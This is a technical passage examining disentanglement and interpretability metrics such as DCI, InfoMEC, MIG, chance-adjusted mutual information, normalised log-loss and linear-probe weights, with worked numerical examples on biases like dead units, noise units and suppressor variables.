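This score is 0 in a network with 2 units, 0.70 with 10 and 0.90 with 1,000. Adding 998 dead units to the 2-unit network would therefore raise the score from 0 to 0.90 without changing how the network encodes anything. The weights $\rho_i$ don't correct for this, because they affect only D.

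For a single feature, we can undo the effect by calculating $m^{1 - C_j}$, the number of equally important units that would give the same entropy. It is 2 in all three cases. Eastwood and Williams avoided the problem in their teapot experiment by giving every model ten units. With random forests as probes, completeness averaged 0.87 for InfoGAN, a generative model, and 0.52 for principal component analysis, a linear method. For a single feature in a ten-unit network, these scores correspond to about 1.3 and 3.0 units. In an SAE with 65,000 units, a score of 0.87 would correspond to about 4.2 units.

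The number of labelled features affects D in the same way, so labelling more features can make a unit look more specialised. If a unit is equally important for two features and irrelevant to the rest, its $D_i$ is 0 when only those two are labelled and 0.57 when five are.

Cao, Nai and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning*, compared networks of about ten units with networks of about a thousand. They point out a further problem with using DCI in such comparisons. Boosted decision trees, when used as the probe, tend to give most units almost no importance, which favours large networks. Their alternative, MED, applies the formula for D to mutual information. The base of its logarithm is the number of features, so adding dead units doesn't change the score.

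### What shares discard

Dividing scores by their total discards information about how strongly the units encode the features. A unit with an adjusted accuracy of 0.02 on one feature and 0 on all the others has $D_i = 1$, the same as a unit that predicts one feature perfectly. If the feature has two balanced classes, the weak unit is right only 51% of the time. It has little weight in a network with stronger units, but the weights are also shares, so if every unit had an adjusted accuracy of 0.02 on its own feature and 0 on the others, D and C would both be 1.

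Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, give an example with two features. Unit 1 has an importance of 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. Unit 2 has importances of 0.01 and 0.09. Unit 1 gets 91% of the weight, so D = 0.957, although unit 2 encodes almost nothing. C is also high, at 0.93. They conclude that D can be high for a representation that isn't disentangled. A defender of DCI could reply that unit 2 is mostly about one feature, and that the third score, informativeness, is meant to detect that the second feature is poorly encoded. Either way, we learn little from a high D without also measuring how well the units encode each feature, for example by the adjusted accuracy of the best unit for that feature.

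Scaling the columns to add up to 1 before calculating D, as Eastwood and colleagues do and as MED does, discards even more. Suppose there are two units, and neither encodes shape. Unit 1 predicts colour perfectly and gets an adjusted accuracy of 0.01 on shape by luck, while unit 2 scores 0 on both. Unit 1's row is then (1, 0.01), and D = 0.92. If we first divide each column by its total, the 0.01 becomes 1. Unit 1 now seems equally important for both features, and D falls to 0. Features that no unit encodes should therefore be removed before the columns are scaled.

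### Subtracting the equal share

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, propose a different way of reducing the matrix, called InfoMEC. Each entry is the mutual information between a unit and a feature, divided by the feature's entropy. Instead of calculating the entropy of the shares, they take the largest share in each row and average over the units. They then subtract the share that each feature would get if the importance were spread equally:

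$$\text{InfoM} = \frac{\bar s - 1/F}{1 - 1/F} , \qquad \bar s = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j P_{ij} .$$

InfoM measures the same property as D. InfoC is the counterpart of C. It averages the largest share in each column over the features and uses $1/m$ in place of $1/F$.

The formula has the same form as chance-adjusted accuracy, with $1/F$ as the chance level. The largest of $F$ shares is at least $1/F$ and at most 1, so InfoM runs from 0, when all features are equally important to each unit, to 1, when only one feature is important to each unit.

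However, subtracting the equal share doesn't remove chance from the entries. In the example with one perfect unit and nine noise units, raw accuracy gives the perfect unit a share of 0.18, and InfoC would be (0.18 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.09. Adjusting the accuracies for chance first would raise InfoC to 1. Hsu and colleagues avoid this problem by using mutual information, which is zero for a noise unit apart from estimation error.

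InfoC depends much less than C on the number of units. For a feature that two units share equally, the scores are:

| Units in the network | C | InfoC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Hsu and colleagues also remove inactive units before counting. A discrete unit is inactive if its value never changes, and a continuous unit is inactive if its range is less than a twentieth of the largest range in the network. The 998 dead units in the earlier example would therefore have no effect on InfoC.

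Using the largest share answers another objection from Sepliarskaia and colleagues, who describe a network with eleven features in which each unit has a share of 0.80 for its main feature and 0.02 for each of the other ten. D is only 0.60, although each unit clearly encodes one main feature. If the remaining 0.20 all belonged to one other feature, D would be 0.79. InfoM is 0.78 in both cases. Which score is preferable depends on whether many weak associations are a bigger concern than one moderate one.

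Unlike D, InfoM gives every active unit the same weight, including a noise unit that passes the test for activity because its values vary over a wide range. On a finite sample, the noise unit's estimated mutual information with each feature is usually slightly above zero, and one estimate is larger by chance. Suppose the unit takes two values and there are two features, each with two balanced classes. The larger estimate then averages 82% of the total, so the unit contributes about 0.64 to the average instead of 0. More data makes both estimates smaller but doesn't make their shares more equal. In D, the same unit's weight shrinks towards zero as the data grow, as long as some other unit is informative. Setting small estimates to zero and leaving out units with nothing left would protect InfoM from noise units too.

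A network with more active units than features can't score perfectly on both InfoM and InfoC if every unit is informative, because some feature must then have at least two units. Hsu and colleagues prioritise InfoM in this case. They compared InfoMEC with DCI on several models and four image collections, using twice as many units as features. The rank correlation was 0.80 between InfoM and D but only 0.59 between InfoC and C. Averaged over the four collections, β-TCVAE had a higher InfoC than Hsu and colleagues' own model (0.59 against 0.50) but a lower C (0.27 against 0.47). They consider the InfoC ranking more plausible because β-TCVAE's training penalises dependence between units, which should make it more compact. The comparison can't show which formula is better, though, because the matrix entries also differed, with DCI using importances from decision trees.

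## Mutual information as a measure of importance

Accuracy depends only on whether a probe's best guess is right. A unit may also rule out some of the classes, or make a class more likely without making it the best guess, and mutual information (MI) includes this information too. To calculate MI for one unit and one feature, we sort the unit's values into $B$ bins and count how often each bin occurs with each class. Let $U$ be the bin, $Y$ the class, and $p(u,k)$ the fraction of inputs in bin $u$ and class $k$. Then

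$$I(U;Y) = \sum_{u,k} p(u,k) \log_2 \frac{p(u,k)}{p(u)\,p_k} = H(Y) - H(Y|U) ,$$

where $H(Y|U)$ is the entropy of the classes within a bin, averaged over the bins. The fraction inside the logarithm compares how often a bin and a class occur together with how often they would if the unit and the feature were independent. For a noise unit it is always 1, so every term is zero. For unit 1 and colour in the toy network, the formula gives 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits.

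MI can't exceed the feature's entropy, which is 5.32 bits for the 40 orientations in dSprites and 1.58 bits for the three shapes. Dividing by the entropy puts all features on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\frac{I(U;Y)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y|U)}{H(Y)} .$$

*TCMI* (Regler, Scheffler and Ghiringhelli, 2020) calls this the fraction of information, and statisticians also call it the uncertainty coefficient. It has the same form as chance-adjusted accuracy, with uncertainty in place of errors. Chance-adjusted accuracy is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error rate to the guesser's.

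"Normalised mutual information" can also mean MI divided by the average of the two variables' entropies. *Ranking by Dependence* (Steck, 2012) points out that on large datasets this version underestimates dependence between variables with many values. Suppose a unit's activations are spread evenly over 20 bins, ten containing only blue images and ten only yellow. The unit determines the colour, so $I/H(Y)$ is 1. But the unit's entropy is 4.32 bits and the colour's is 1 bit, so dividing by their average, 2.66 bits, gives only 0.38.

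### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, turned normalised MI into a score for a whole network, the mutual information gap (MIG). It averages the normalised gap between the best and second-best units over the $F$ features:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{F} \sum_{j=1}^{F} \frac{I(U_{(1)};Y_j) - I(U_{(2)};Y_j)}{H(Y_j)} ,$$

where $U_{(1)}$ and $U_{(2)}$ are the best and second-best units for feature $j$.

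Chen and colleagues subtract the runner-up's normalised MI from the best unit's before averaging, so that the score is lower when several units share a feature, either because the features are mixed or because one unit duplicates another. For example, let colour and shape each be 0 or 1, and suppose unit 1 is their sum and unit 2 their difference. Each unit carries 0.5 bits about each feature. Averaging the best scores without subtracting would give 0.5, but MIG is 0.

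MIG doesn't detect the opposite fault, where one unit carries several features. If unit 1 has a different value for each of the four combinations of colour and shape, and unit 2 is noise, unit 1 carries 1 bit about colour and 1 bit about shape, and MIG is 1, the highest possible score. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that this can happen on simple data when a strong training penalty gathers all the information into one unit, and it excludes such cases from its experiments.

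MIG also depends on which features are averaged. Chen and colleagues treated shape as noise when they scored models on dSprites, so their MIG covers only size, orientation, x-position and y-position. Their score isn't comparable with a MIG averaged over all five features.

### When accuracy and MI disagree

Suppose a feature has four balanced classes. Unit A reveals only whether the input belongs to the first two classes or the last two. Unit B indicates the correct class 55% of the time and each of the other three 15% of the time.

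| | Raw accuracy | Adjusted accuracy | MI (bits) | Normalised MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Unit B | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Unit B has the higher accuracy, but unit A carries more than three times as much information. The two rankings still disagree after adjusting for chance, because both units have the same chance level. They disagree because unit A's errors are more informative. When a probe on unit A is wrong, the right answer is the other class of the pair, whereas when a probe on unit B is wrong, the right answer could be any of three classes.

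Unit B is better if we can use only one unit and need a single answer, but unit A is more useful in combination with other units. Adding a unit that reveals which member of the pair is present would raise unit A's accuracy to 100%. Adding a second copy of unit B with independent errors wouldn't raise unit B's accuracy at all, because we would have no reason to trust one copy over the other when they disagree.

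Accuracy and MI can rank variables differently even with two balanced classes. *A Semidefinite Programming Based Search Strategy for Feature Selection* (Naghibi, Hoffmann and Pfister, 2014) gives an example. One variable is always on for the first class and on half of the time for the second. Another is on 90% of the time for the first class and 30% for the second. The best accuracy is 75% using the first variable and 80% using the second, but the first has the higher MI, 0.311 bits compared with 0.296, because the class is certain on the quarter of inputs where that variable is off.

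When classes are unequal, the most accurate probe may not use an informative unit, but the unit's MI with the feature is still above zero. Suppose 10% of inputs belong to a rare class. The unit is on for about a fifth of inputs, and 40% of those are rare, compared with only 2% of the inputs where it is off. The feature's entropy is 0.469 bits, of which 0.316 remain once we know whether the unit is on, so the unit carries 0.15 bits, or a third of the total. The best guess is "common" whether the unit is on or off, so accuracy is 90% with or without the unit. The unit would still help a researcher find rare inputs, since searching only the inputs where it is on would turn up 84% of the rare ones.

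Naghibi and colleagues argue on these grounds that MI is fairly robust to unequal classes. They compare two variables for a rare class that again makes up 10% of inputs. The first is active on half of the rare inputs and never on common ones, which allows 95% accuracy. The second is active on all the rare inputs and a fifth of the common ones, and has the higher MI (0.206 bits against 0.186). The 18% error rate they give for the second variable is that of a probe that answers "rare" whenever the variable is active. The most accurate probe always answers "common" and is wrong 10% of the time, so here too the variable carries information about the class without improving accuracy.

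### Fano's inequality

Accuracy and MI still constrain each other. Let $e$ be the error rate of a probe on the unit, and let $h(e)$ be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $e$. Fano's inequality states that

$$h(e) + e \log_2 (K - 1) \ge H(Y) - I(U;Y) .$$

The right side is the uncertainty that remains once we know the unit's value. We could remove it by first learning whether the probe's answer is right, which takes $h(e)$ bits on average. If the answer is wrong, we would also need to learn which of the other $K - 1$ classes is correct, which takes at most $\log_2(K - 1)$ more bits. The remaining uncertainty can't be larger than the average total.

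The two sides of Fano's inequality are equal for unit B because its errors are evenly spread. No unit with 0.29 bits about four balanced classes can therefore allow an accuracy above 55%. The Hellman–Raviv bound gives a lower limit on accuracy, because it says the best probe's error rate is at most half of the remaining uncertainty in bits. Unit A leaves 1 bit, so its accuracy must be at least 50%, and it is 50%. Fano's inequality would have allowed up to 81% for the same MI. Unit A thus has the lowest accuracy possible for its MI and unit B has the highest, which is why unit B ranks above unit A on accuracy but below it on MI.

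*Using Monte Carlo Tree Search to Calculate Mutual Information in High Dimensions* (2023) plots the upper and lower limits on the best achievable error rate for two balanced classes. The limits are equal at 0 bits and at 1 bit of MI, but at half a bit the best error rate can be anywhere from 11% to 25%. Raising MI lowers both limits but doesn't guarantee a lower error rate, and Naghibi and colleagues criticise other writers for claiming that it does.

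When there are many classes, a simpler version is convenient. Since $h(e)$ is at most 1 bit, the inequality for equally common classes implies

$$1 - e \le \frac{I(U;Y) + 1}{\log_2 K} ,$$

which is the standard form in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019), here in bits. A unit with 1 bit about the 40 orientations can't allow more than 38% accuracy. For unit A, the simpler version gives a limit of 100%, which is no help.

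Fano's inequality also gives a minimum for MI when we know only the accuracy, but *Estimating mutual information in high dimensions via classification error* (2016) warns that this may be a vast underestimate. An accuracy of 50% on four balanced classes guarantees only 0.21 bits, and unit A has almost five times that. The confusion matrix, which shows how often the probe predicts each class for each true class, gives a better minimum. *Population coding strategies in human tactile afferents* uses this matrix to calculate the MI between true and decoded stimuli because the matrix captures how the errors are distributed. For unit A, this method gives the full 1 bit. For the unit that moves the probability of the rare class between 2% and 40%, it gives 0 bits, since the most accurate probe always predicts the same class. To measure that unit's information, we need the probe's probabilities as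 well as its predictions.

### The MI of a noise unit

As the InfoM example showed, a noise unit's estimated MI is usually slightly above zero, so MI needs adjusting for chance too. The usual estimate, called the plug-in estimate, puts the observed fractions into the MI formula. By chance, some combinations of bin and class occur slightly more often than expected and others slightly less. Every such deviation counts as dependence in the formula, and the deviations can't cancel because MI is never negative.

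With $N$ inputs, the average estimate for a noise unit is approximately

$$\frac{(B - 1)(K - 1)}{2N} \text{ nats} .$$

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. The numerator, $d$, is the number of cells in the table of bins and classes that can vary freely once the totals are fixed. If some combinations of bin and class never occur, Steck recommends a smaller, effective value of $d$.

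With the usual 20 bins and 10,000 inputs, a noise unit gets $19 \times 39 / 20{,}000 \approx 0.037$ nats for orientation, which has 40 classes, and 0.002 nats for shape, which has three. MI thus favours features with many classes, while raw accuracy on balanced classes favours features with few. Dividing by the feature's entropy reduces the bias in MI but doesn't remove it. The normalised scores are 0.010 for orientation and 0.0017 for shape, so the noise unit still appears to encode orientation about six times as well.

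These numbers are small next to the MI of a good unit, but they add up in importance shares. Suppose one of ten units carries 1 bit about orientation and the other nine are noise. The noise units have an estimated 0.053 bits each, which together reduce the good unit's share from 100% to just under 70%. If the good unit carried 1 bit about shape instead, its share would be 98%. MIG is less vulnerable because the estimates for the best and second-best units are too high by similar amounts, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the error.

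For a given feature, the bias is the same for all units that occupy the same number of bins, so it doesn't usually favour one noise unit over another. SAE units can be an exception. A unit that is always either off or at a single value occupies only two bins, so its expected noise score for a 40-class feature is 0.002 nats instead of 0.037. A unit with more varied values would look more informative even if both were noise.

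### Adjusting for quantification

Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *A Framework to Adjust Dependency Measure Estimates for Chance*, give a general correction. Let $\hat D$ be any estimated measure of dependence and $E_0$ its expected value when the variables are independent. The adjusted measure is

$$\frac{\hat D - E_0}{\max \hat D - E_0} .$$

This is the same formula as for chance-adjusted accuracy, and Romano and colleagues present Cohen's kappa as the earliest systematic use of the idea. Applying the formula to MI gives the adjusted mutual information. We can get $E_0$ from the approximation above or by shuffling labels. If a unit has an estimated MI of 0.40 nats with orientation, and we take the entropy of 3.69 nats as the maximum, the adjustment lowers its normalised score from 0.108 to 0.099.

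*Single Neurons in the Avian Auditory Cortex Encode Individual Identity* applies a similar correction to recordings from birds' brains. Some cells had heard calls from four birds and others from eight, so the paper uses the mean MI of 1,000 randomised confusion matrices to correct each cell's score.

Romano and colleagues' own experiments use other measures of dependence, including the maximal information coefficient (MIC), which tries many grids of bins and keeps the highest normalised MI. For two independent variables, MIC averaged 0.36 on samples of 20 points and 0.25 on samples of 80, although it should be 0. After the adjustment, the average was close to 0 and no longer depended on the sample size.

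### Adjusting for ranking

A score that is correct on average can still be unsuitable for ranking, because which score comes out highest also depends on how much the estimates vary. Romano and colleagues distinguish quantification, where the score should be right on average, from ranking, where equally strong relationships should have the same chance of coming first.

They demonstrated this with two independent variables and samples of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 points. Each sample should have had the highest squared correlation equally often, but the sample of 20 had it most often, and still did after the adjustment because its estimates varied most. Dividing by the standard deviation under independence, which they call standardisation, made all five samples equally likely to have the highest value. When the variables were related, however, standardisation favoured the largest sample, because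 the same relationship is more standard deviations above zero in a larger sample.

The number of categories a variable has can bias its score, just as sample size can. Romano and colleagues compared a two-valued and a three-valued variable, both independent of the class, on 100 data points with two classes. They scored each variable by Gini gain, a measure for choosing splits in decision trees. The three-valued variable scored higher 70% of the time.

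No single correction gives a fair ranking in every case, so they propose subtracting a high quantile of the scores expected under independence, whose level $\alpha$ the user can tune. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the penalties in this example are 0.036 for two values and 0.053 for three. These come from an upper bound that is quick to calculate. The exact quantiles would be lower, at about 0.019 and 0.030.

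On World Health Organization data with many missing values, they looked for the variable most related to the number of deaths from breast cancer. The squared correlation, raw or adjusted, was highest for the amount of foreign aid a country gives, which was available for few countries. With standardisation or the tunable penalty, the number of new breast cancer cases ranked first. They also built random forests on 19 datasets with the tuned penalty in place of plain Gini gain. Predictions improved significantly on ten datasets and got worse on three. Most of the changes were small, but on an HIV dataset whose variables have up to 21 categories, the AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.90.

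Steck had proposed an earlier criterion specifically for MI. Under independence, the plug-in estimate $\hat I$ in nats has a mean of $d/(2N)$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2}/N$. Steck wanted a score that measures weak relationships in standard deviations but ranks strong ones by their MI, whatever the number of categories. His solution, standardized information, is

$$\sqrt{2N\hat I} - \sqrt{d} .$$

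Suppose a unit with 20 bins has these estimates on 10,000 inputs:

| | Orientation (40 classes) | Shape (3 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate (nats) | 0.04000 | 0.00400 |
| Expected for a noise unit | 0.03705 | 0.00190 |
| Difference | 0.00295 | 0.00210 |
| Difference in standard deviations | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Standardized information | 1.1 | 2.8 |

The plug-in estimate is ten times higher for orientation than for shape, and it is still higher for orientation after we subtract the expected value. But standardized information is higher for shape, and the evidence that the unit encodes shape is strong. The evidence for orientation is weak, because its score is 1.5 standard deviations, which a noise unit could easily reach.

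To report how much of a feature a unit encodes, we should subtract the expected value and rescale. We also have to account for the standard deviation when deciding which of several weak relationships is most likely to be real, particularly if the features have different numbers of classes or labelled inputs.

### How the bins affect the result

No number of bins is correct in general. Verleysen, Rossi and François (2009), in *Advances in Feature Selection with Mutual Information*, list MI estimates' dependence on smoothing parameters such as this as one of the method's three main limitations. Regler and colleagues add that these arbitrary settings can change the ranking of variables. *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) uses 50 bins for one dataset and 20 for another in the same set of experiments. With the same number of inputs and classes, a noise unit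 would score about 2.6 times as high with 50 bins as with 20.

Using too few bins loses information. A unit with 20 bins can carry at most 4.32 bits, so even a unit that encoded the 40 orientations perfectly would have a normalised MI of only 0.81. Locatello and colleagues describe using 20 bins for the feature's entropy as well, which would restore the maximum to 1 here.

The MI also depends on where the bin edges fall. Suppose a unit's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the image is blue when the value is below 0.5 and yellow when it is above. Two equal bins give the full 1 bit. With three, the middle bin contains both colours and the MI falls to 0.67 bits. With 21, the MI is 0.95 bits.

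Equal-width bins are a poor fit for SAE units, which are off on most inputs and occasionally reach high values. With 20 bins between zero and the unit's maximum, every activation below 5% of the maximum falls into the same bin as "off". If the unit usually responds weakly to the feature, this binning discards most of its information about the feature. Giving "off" its own bin and dividing only the positive values would avoid this.

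For variational autoencoders, researchers also have to decide which values to bin. The encoder gives each unit a mean and a variance for every image, then samples the unit's value from that distribution. Chen and colleagues defined MIG for the sampled values, whereas Locatello and colleagues use the means. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports MIG for both and finds that the noise lowers it, as expected. The choice can matter a lot for a nearly dead unit. If the unit's mean varies by only a thousandth but does so in step with colour, binning the means over that tiny range would give high MI, because MI doesn't depend on a variable's scale. The sampled values would give almost none, because the noise would hide the variation.

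### Normalised log-loss

A probe that gives probabilities offers a way to estimate MI without bins. Its log-loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that it assigned to the correct class. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, used it to evaluate SAEs trained on image models. For each pair of unit and class, they fitted a logistic probe, which turns a weighted value of the unit plus a constant (the bias) into a probability. They then compared its loss $L$ with the loss $L_0$ of a probe that has only the constant:

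$$R = 1 - \frac{L}{L_0} .$$

The connection with MI follows from the definition of entropy. A probe without access to the unit does best by assigning each class its overall frequency, which gives an average loss of $H(Y)$. A probe that outputs the true probability of each class given the unit's value has an average loss of $H(Y|U)$, so $R$ equals $I(U;Y)/H(Y)$, the normalised MI. Any other probabilities give a higher loss on average, so on enough new data $R$ is a lower bound on normalised MI. *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells* makes the same connection for models of visual cortex cells, where the average log-probability of the correct class approximates the conditional entropy.

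For the unit that moves the probability of a rare class between 2% and 40%, a probe that learns these two probabilities has a loss of 0.316 bits, while a constant prediction has a loss of 0.469 bits. $R$ is therefore 0.33, although the probe is no more accurate than always answering "common".

Scoring on held-out inputs also removes the upward bias of the plug-in estimate. A probe fitted to a noise unit learns a small weight by chance, which makes its predictions on new inputs slightly worse than a constant prediction, so $R$ averages just below zero. Using the same held-out inputs to pick the best of many units would still inflate $R$.

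Beattie and colleagues scored 16,384-unit SAEs on ADE20K, a set of photographs with every region labeled, and compared them with older methods for finding structure in the same activations. They divided each image into small patches and selected the best unit for each class. Purity is the fraction of a unit's 16 most strongly activating patches that share a label.

| Method | Normalised log-loss ($R$) | Purity |
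|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | 0.001 | 0.795 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.259 | 0.612 |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation | 0.209 | 0.696 |
| SAE | 0.441 | 0.748 |

K-means has the highest purity but almost no reduction in loss, probably because it assigns each patch to just one of 16,384 clusters. A cluster may therefore contain only one kind of object and still miss nearly all the patches that show it. The log-loss is measured on every patch, including the missed ones, while purity is measured only on the strongest activations. An SAE variant that keeps a fixed number of active units and learns general units before specific ones raised $R$ to 0.479.

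$R$ can also be low because a logistic probe's probability can only rise or only fall as the unit's value increases. Suppose a unit is equally often 0, 1 or 2, and the class is present exactly when it is 1. The unit determines the class, so the normalised MI is 1, but the probe's best weight is zero and $R$ is 0. Binning the unit's values would reveal the relationship. This matters less for SAE units if, as researchers hope, a unit is off when its concept is absent and more active when the concept is clearly present.

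## Linear-probe weights as a measure of importance

A linear probe scores all the units together, whereas accuracy and mutual information score each unit on its own. The probe predicts a feature from a weighted sum of the units' values, $w_1 u_1 + \dots + w_m u_m$, plus a constant. To fill one column of the importance matrix, researchers first standardise the units, rescaling each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then fit the probe and take the absolute value of each weight, since a unit that falls when the image is yellow is as informative as one that rises.

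If the feature has more than two classes, each unit has one weight per class, and researchers usually average the absolute values. Adding the same number to all of a unit's weights would change this average without changing any prediction, because the standard probe depends only on the differences between the classes' weighted sums. A penalty on large weights removes this ambiguity.

For a probe fitted by least squares, the weight of unit $i$ is

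$$w_i = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y, \tilde u_i)}{\text{Var}(\tilde u_i)} ,$$

where $Y$ is the feature and $\tilde u_i$ is what remains of unit $i$ after subtracting the best linear prediction of it from the other units. A weight therefore measures what a unit adds to the others, whereas MI and single-unit accuracy measure what it carries alone. The two can be very different when units are correlated.

### A useless unit with half of the weight

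Let colour be −1 for blue images and 1 for yellow ones, and let the disturbance be a random number, independent of colour, with a standard deviation of 2. Unit 1 is colour plus the disturbance, and unit 2 is the disturbance alone. A probe on unit 1 is right 69% of the time, while a probe on unit 2, which has zero MI with colour, is right 50% of the time. Unit 1 minus unit 2 is exactly the colour, so the best probe on both units has weights of 1 and −1 and is always right. Because these weights are equal in size, the two units are equally important by this measure.

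This follows from the formula. The best prediction of unit 2 from unit 1 is 0.8 times unit 1, which leaves a remainder of 0.2 times the disturbance minus 0.8 times the colour. Unit 2 alone carries no information about colour, but this remainder is mostly colour with the sign reversed.

Standardising the units barely helps. It changes the shares from 50% each to 53% and 47%, and the shares get closer to equal as the disturbance gets stronger. Adjusting for chance doesn't help either, because unit 2's weight isn't due to luck. If we shuffled the labels and refitted the probe, both weights would be close to zero, so subtracting these chance weights from the original ones would leave the shares almost unchanged. More data would only make the estimate of unit 2's weight, −1, more precise.

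Statisticians call unit 2 a suppressor variable. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses the same example for brain recordings, with a heartbeat as the disturbance. In another of its examples, the useless channel gets twice the weight of the useful one. After standardising, the useless channel's share of the weight would be 30%, so in that case rescaling at least ranks the channels correctly.

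Whether the weight is wrong depends on the question. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes inputs that are statistically related to the target from inputs that influence the model's prediction. Unit 2 only influences the prediction, so it is needed to read colour as accurately as possible but should be ignored when identifying which units encode colour. Haufe and colleagues make the same contrast between a brain-computer interface, which only has to decode accurately, and a surgeon deciding where to cut.

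More elaborate methods for explaining a probe often have the same problem. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists many popular methods that assign importance to suppressors, and notes that several gradient-based ones reduce to the weights when the model is linear.

### Haufe's transformation

Haufe and colleagues propose multiplying the weights by the covariances between the units, which gives the covariance of each unit with the probe's output. In the example, unit 1 has a variance of 5, unit 2 has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. The calculation is

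$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} ,$$

which correctly gives all the importance to unit 1. In general one also divides by the variance of the probe's output, which is 1 here.

The transformation measures how each unit relates to the feature on its own. For a least-squares probe without a penalty, a unit's covariance with the probe's output equals its covariance with the feature, which we could have calculated without a probe. With two classes, this covariance is proportional to the difference between the unit's average values in the two classes. The transformed weights therefore don't measure what a unit adds in combination with others, which was the reason for using a probe on all the units.

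If standardised units are uncorrelated, the weights and the transformed weights are proportional. Suppressors are therefore less of a worry in image models such as β-TCVAE, whose training penalises dependence between units, than in language models, where nothing discourages it.

### Copies and scales

Suppose two units are identical and each predicts the feature perfectly. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives the same predictions, so the data can't determine how to divide the importance between them. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared weights, gives each copy 0.5. Lasso penalises the absolute weights, so its penalty is the same for any split without negative weights, such as 0.5 and 0.5 or 1 and 0. When real units are almost copies, which one gets the weight depends on small chance variations in the sample, and another sample may reverse the result. Completeness would be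 1 if one copy had all the weight and lower if they shared it, even though the network is the same.

Without a penalty, the weights of near-copies are also imprecise. Suppose two standardised units have a correlation of 0.99 and the probe's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 inputs, the standard error is about 0.35 for each weight but 0.05 for the sum of the two weights. Haufe's transformation helps because it gives both copies the same importance however the probe divides the weight between them.

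Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, use an elastic net, which combines the Lasso and ridge penalties. The Lasso penalty removes units that contribute little, and the ridge penalty encourages the probe to keep groups of correlated units together.

Correlated features cause a similar problem. Joshi and colleagues tested an artificial encoder with one unit per feature, but made one feature a deterministic function of another. Disentanglement should have been 1, but it was lower because two units now carried the same information and the probe could use either. The drop was smaller with 20 features than with 5, but more data didn't remove it.

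A unit's weight also depends on the scale of its values. Multiplying the values by ten divides the weight by ten, so researchers standardise the values before fitting the probe. This matters even more when the probe is fitted with a penalty on large weights, because a unit with small values needs a large weight and is therefore penalised more.

Standardising can make the weights of SAE units small, because most of these units are rarely on. Suppose two units take values of 0 or 1, and switching either on adds 1 to the probe's output. If one is on for half of the inputs and the other for 1%, their standardised weights are 0.50 and 0.10. The standardised weight measures how much a unit contributes to differences in the probe's output across the whole dataset, while the original weight measures what it contributes when it is on.

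### Many small weights

A noise unit's weight is rarely exactly zero. Suppose a probe is fitted to 1,000 inputs, with one unit whose true weight is 1, 100 standardised noise units, and errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each noise unit's weight varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $0.5/\sqrt{1000} = 0.016$, and its absolute value averages 0.8 times this, or 0.0126. The absolute weights of the 100 noise units add up to about 1.26, so the true unit has only $1/2.26$, or about 44%, of the total absolute weight. The true unit is still easy to identify from the individual weights, but the shares suggest that most of the importance lies in the other units.

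With 10,000 inputs, the true unit's share would be about 71%, but it would be only 20% if there were also 1,000 noise units. Haufe's transformation makes this problem worse. It compares each noise unit with the whole feature rather than with the part the other units don't explain, so the chance covariances are larger and the true unit's share falls from 44% to about 26%.

Subtracting the average noise weight from every entry and replacing negative results with zero would raise the share from 44% to about 72%. Squaring the weights before dividing by their total would raise it to about 98%, because squaring shrinks small numbers the most. Neither change would help with the suppressor, whose weight is large.

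Lasso removes small weights during fitting. For uncorrelated standardised units, it moves every least-squares weight towards zero by a fixed amount λ and sets those smaller than λ to zero. In this example, the λ that gives the best predictions is about 0.03. About five noise units keep tiny nonzero weights, and the true unit has about 97% of the total. However, a unit with a true weight of 0.02 would usually be removed too. Lasso would keep the suppressor unless the penalty were strong, because dropping it makes the predictions much worse.

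We could also add a copy of every unit to the probe, with its values shuffled across inputs. The weights of these copies show how large a weight can get by chance, so we could set to zero the weight of every unit that doesn't exceed the largest of them. With 101 copies, each noise unit has a 1 in 102 chance of passing, so on average about one of the 100 noise units still would. Repeating the shuffle or requiring a wider margin makes the test stricter. The suppressor passes easily because its shuffled copy no longer matches the disturbance in unit 1 and can't cancel it.

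### Permutation and tree importances

Researchers can also measure importance directly with permutation importance. They fit a probe on all the units, shuffle one unit's values across held-out inputs, and measure how much worse the predictions become. This works for any kind of probe and doesn't depend on a unit's scale. Shuffling a noise unit makes no difference on average, so noise units contribute much less to the total importance. In the example with 100 noise units, the true unit would have about 99% of the total if we measured importance as the increase in squared error on 1,000 held-out inputs.

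Suppressors can still have a permutation importance above zero. In the colour example, shuffling unit 1 reduces the probe's accuracy from 100% to 50%, and shuffling unit 2, the suppressor, reduces it to 64%. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives this result for a similar model, where permutation importance was always higher for the informative variable but was above zero for the suppressor when the two were correlated.

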